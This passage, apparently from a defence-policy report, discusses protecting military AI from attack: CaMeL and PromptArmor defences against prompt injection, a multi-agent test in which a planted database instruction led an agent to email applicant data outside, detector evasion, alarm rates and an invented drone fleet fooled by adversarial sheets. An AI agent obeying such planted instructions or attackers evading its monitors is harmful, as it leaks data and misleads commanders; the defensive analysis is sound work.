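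Changing what reviewers see on the screen is easy, even after a system is deployed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people the evidence an AI had collected for a fact-checking task, without its verdict, helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people managing uncrewed vehicles made better use of an automated aid when they had more insight into its advice, but not when they saw its confidence. Confidence scores are especially unreliable for detecting attacks, since the doctored photograph of Healy Hall scored 99.9 percent.

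If a disguise hides a tank from the model, the model draws no box around it, and reviewers who check the model's detections have nothing to correct. The aircraft experiments did not measure errors of this kind. To find them, analysts would have to look at a random sample of the images in which the model found nothing. If they checked 1 in 100, and an attack had hidden tanks in 300 images, they would see about three of those images.

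### Restricting what an agent can do

An agent's owner can limit the damage from prompt injection without making the language model any better at resisting it. The simplest way is to remove permissions the agent doesn't need. For example, an agent that sorts incoming reports doesn't need to send email outside the organisation, and one that answers questions about stock levels doesn't need to change the stock records. An administrator can usually remove these permissions while the system is running. The drawback is that people have to do any work the agent is no longer allowed to do.

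Some agents need to both read untrusted text and act. For example, a logistics officer might ask an agent to find the new delivery date in a supplier's email and enter it in the schedule. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a design for such agents, called CaMeL, in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends it.

1. A planning model sees only the officer's request. It writes a short program that opens the email, extracts the date and updates the schedule.
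2. A second model reads the email. It has no tools and can only return a value, in this case a date.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of which values came from the email, and can check each action against rules, such as who may receive the schedule.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the schedule to a stranger, that instruction can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. But the email can still contain a false date. The design protects the agent's actions but doesn't ensure that the information it reads is true, which is a serious limit for an intelligence agency. The design also suits a fixed task better than an investigation in which each document determines where to look next.

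*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) measured the effect on security and useful work for agents built on two fairly weak models. It also tested PromptArmor, which uses a language model to look for planted instructions and remove them.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | None | 45% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | PromptArmor | 12.5% | 75% |
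| GPT-4o mini | CaMeL | 5% | 32.5% |
| Llama | None | 25% | 35% |
| Llama | PromptArmor | 5% | 35% |
| Llama | CaMeL | 2.5% | 25% |

CaMeL stopped the most attacks, but with it the GPT-4o mini agent completed less than half as many tasks. PromptArmor looks like the better choice, since it blocked most attacks without reducing the agent's useful work. However, an attacker who adapts to its filtering model may get past it, as Nasr and colleagues did with other detectors.

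Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models lose less by working within CaMeL's limits. They also found a gap in its protection when one agent passes text to another. They set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL defence, and asked them to summarise job applicants from a database and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, an office messaging service. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

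Across a larger set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately. Passing untrusted data between agents through a separate channel reduced the rate to zero. Checking the Department of Defense's many agents one by one wouldn't reveal this kind of gap between agents.

Other results are less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026) tried a simplified CaMeL-style control and another permission control on agents that type commands into a computer, and neither clearly reduced the number of successful attacks. This result applies only to the adaptations tested, but it shows that a product can follow a well-known design and still protect very little. *CapLite* (2026) tested permission checks for agents on small language models, the kind that might run on a vehicle. Removing the part that checks each action let 106 of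 7,432 attacks through and raised task completion by 5.6 percentage points. Even without an attack, the protected agents completed only about a quarter of their tasks. *CapLite* also cites the objection that researchers have hardly tested checks outside the model against attackers who adapt to them.

Permission checks are easiest to add if every action already passes through one place. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a design in which a trusted monitor allows or denies each use of a tool, including each attempt to read an outside document. If an agent instead has a dozen separate connections to other systems, engineers must find them all before they can check every action.

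### Noticing an attack

An army that discovers a weakness needs records to find out whether an enemy has already used it. The records need to cover what the model received, what it returned, which version was running and what the user did next. For a drone, saving one small picture with each detection could be enough. At half a megabyte each, 50 detections a day would take up 25 megabytes a day, which fits easily on a memory card. The records need encryption because the enemy may recover the drone. Engineers can add logging to most hosted systems after deployment, but they can't recover what happened before then.

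Automatic alarms are harder to get right because attacks are rare. Suppose a monitor detects 90 percent of doctored images and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal ones. On a day with 50,000 images, of which 10 are doctored, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. When 98 percent of alarms are false, analysts may stop checking them, as the operators of one weapon did when its warning light was always red. Analysts might catch more attacks with a monitor that has a lower detection rate but far fewer false alarms.

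The owner of a hosted model can also limit what an attacker learns from it. Lohn mentions capping the number of queries or deliberately making the answers less precise. Li and colleagues' attack needed 800 detector runs for each scene and succeeded 37 percent of the time with only 200, so a low enough cap would have made it less effective. Legitimate users also lose some convenience, and a cap does nothing once the enemy has captured a copy of the model.

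Units need somewhere to report strange behaviour by a system, even when they can't tell an attack from an ordinary error. One tank labelled as a truck means little, but the same mistake from five units facing the same enemy brigade is good reason to investigate. A presidential order of June 2026 set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that involves AI companies (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). But a company won't see how its model behaves on a drone without a radio link, so armed forces need their own reporting channels.

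Red teams can find a weakness before an enemy does. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that red teams should judge an attack by whether it makes the system fail at its purpose, even if nobody has broken into a computer. Because a model may fail on one attempt and not on the next, they want testers to record the conditions and the success rate, so that engineers can repeat the test after a repair. The team needs to test again whenever the model, its data sources or its permissions change, and also when none of them has changed, because the attackers' tools will have improved.

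### A fleet of 1,000 drones

In this invented example, an army has 1,000 reconnaissance drones, and its red team finds that a printed sheet on a tank's roof makes the drones' detector label the tank as a truck. The detector finds 90 percent of ordinary tanks but only 20 percent of tanks with a sheet. About every few days, 700 of the drones return to a base. The other 300 are with distant units that engineers would need three months to reach.

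The army can change its orders within hours, telling units that a road may have tanks on it even if the drones have reported only trucks. The ground software can also show both tanks and trucks as "vehicle", so that the enemy no longer gains much by using the sheet to make a tank look like a truck. Users can then no longer tell tanks from trucks, and the change wouldn't help if the sheet hid the tank from the software altogether.

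Analysts could restore the distinction between tanks and trucks by checking every picture the system labels as a truck. If each of 1,000 drones reports 50 trucks a day, they would have 50,000 pictures to check. At 20 seconds per picture, this would take 278 hours, or the full working day of 35 people. Two people would be enough if they checked only the 5 percent of pictures from areas where a tank would change a commander's plans. The work would be monotonous because nearly every picture would show a real truck.

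The next option is to go back to an earlier model. Suppose the old version finds only 80 percent of ordinary tanks but 60 percent of those under a sheet, because it happens to rely on other features. If s is the share of enemy tanks that carry a sheet, the share that each model finds is:

current model = 90 − 70s percent

earlier model = 80 − 20s percent

The earlier model is better once more than one tank in five carries a sheet (s > 0.2). Switching back to it is only a stopgap, because the enemy may have captured that version too and could design a new sheet for it. The army could also keep the current model on half the drones and load the earlier one onto the rest. The enemy would then need a sheet that works against both models, and a tank that two drones label differently would attract attention.

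Engineers can meanwhile retrain the detector on pictures of the sheet. The new version has to be tested and approved, and it will still have other weaknesses. The 700 drones near a base could have it within a week of approval. For three months the fleet would use both versions, so commanders would need a list of which drones had which.

Adding a thermal camera would take longest. If each camera cost $20,000 to buy and fit, equipping the fleet would cost $20 million, and the extra weight might shorten the drones' flying time. It could be worth the money for drones with ten years of service left. For cheap drones that last a few weeks, the army would do better to build the camera into the next production batch.

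Finally, the army can withdraw the drones. Suppose human observers would find half of all tanks. The current model does worse than that only if more than 57 percent of tanks carry a sheet, and the earlier model never does. Withdrawal therefore looks like a mistake if only the number of tanks found matters. But a false report that a road is clear can be worse than no report, because troops may drive down it without precautions.

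The decision would also change if the drones were armed and chose their own targets. A pattern that makes a bus look like a missile launcher could then lead a drone to kill everyone on board, which is far worse than the flight wasted when a sheet hides a tank. In that case, the army should switch off automatic target selection the same day and keep using the drones under human control, if they have a radio link that allows it.

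### What has to be there from the start

Nearly every option in the drone example relies on something that the designers put in or left out years earlier.

| Measure | Earliest effect | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| New orders and labels | Hours | Ground software that the army can change |
| Human checks | Days | Pictures that reach an analyst |
| Earlier model | Days for 700 drones, three months for the rest | A safe way to install a model, and a saved copy of the old one |
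| Retrained model | Weeks or months | The same installation method, and recorded pictures to train on |
| Second sensor | Months or years | Spare space, power and a data connection |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Another way to do the job |

The drone should accept a model through its port only if the file has a valid digital signature. Otherwise, an enemy who gets hold of the drone could load their own model. Secure devices often also refuse older versions of their software, so that an attacker can't bring back a flaw that engineers have fixed. That protection would also stop the army from returning to the earlier model unless it can sign the old file again as a new release. Engineers have to work out how to do this before an emergency and test it on real drones.

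Replaceable parts make the other repairs easier. If the detector passes its results to the rest of the drone in a documented format, another supplier's model can replace it. Changing the detector may mean testing the whole aircraft again if the original contractor combined it with the navigation and camera controls in one program.

A fallback depends partly on having enough trained people. A targeting staff of 20 can't go back to the old methods if those methods took 2,000 people, or if nobody has practised them for five years. An army can start regular exercises without the system at any time, but it can't quickly rehire or retrain the staff it has cut. The exercises also show commanders how much they would lose by switching the system off, which they need to know before deciding whether to do so.

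Owners have the fewest choices with a missile that was sealed without a port, a data recorder or a radio link. Unless they take it apart, they can only take it out of service or change the orders for when to fire it.
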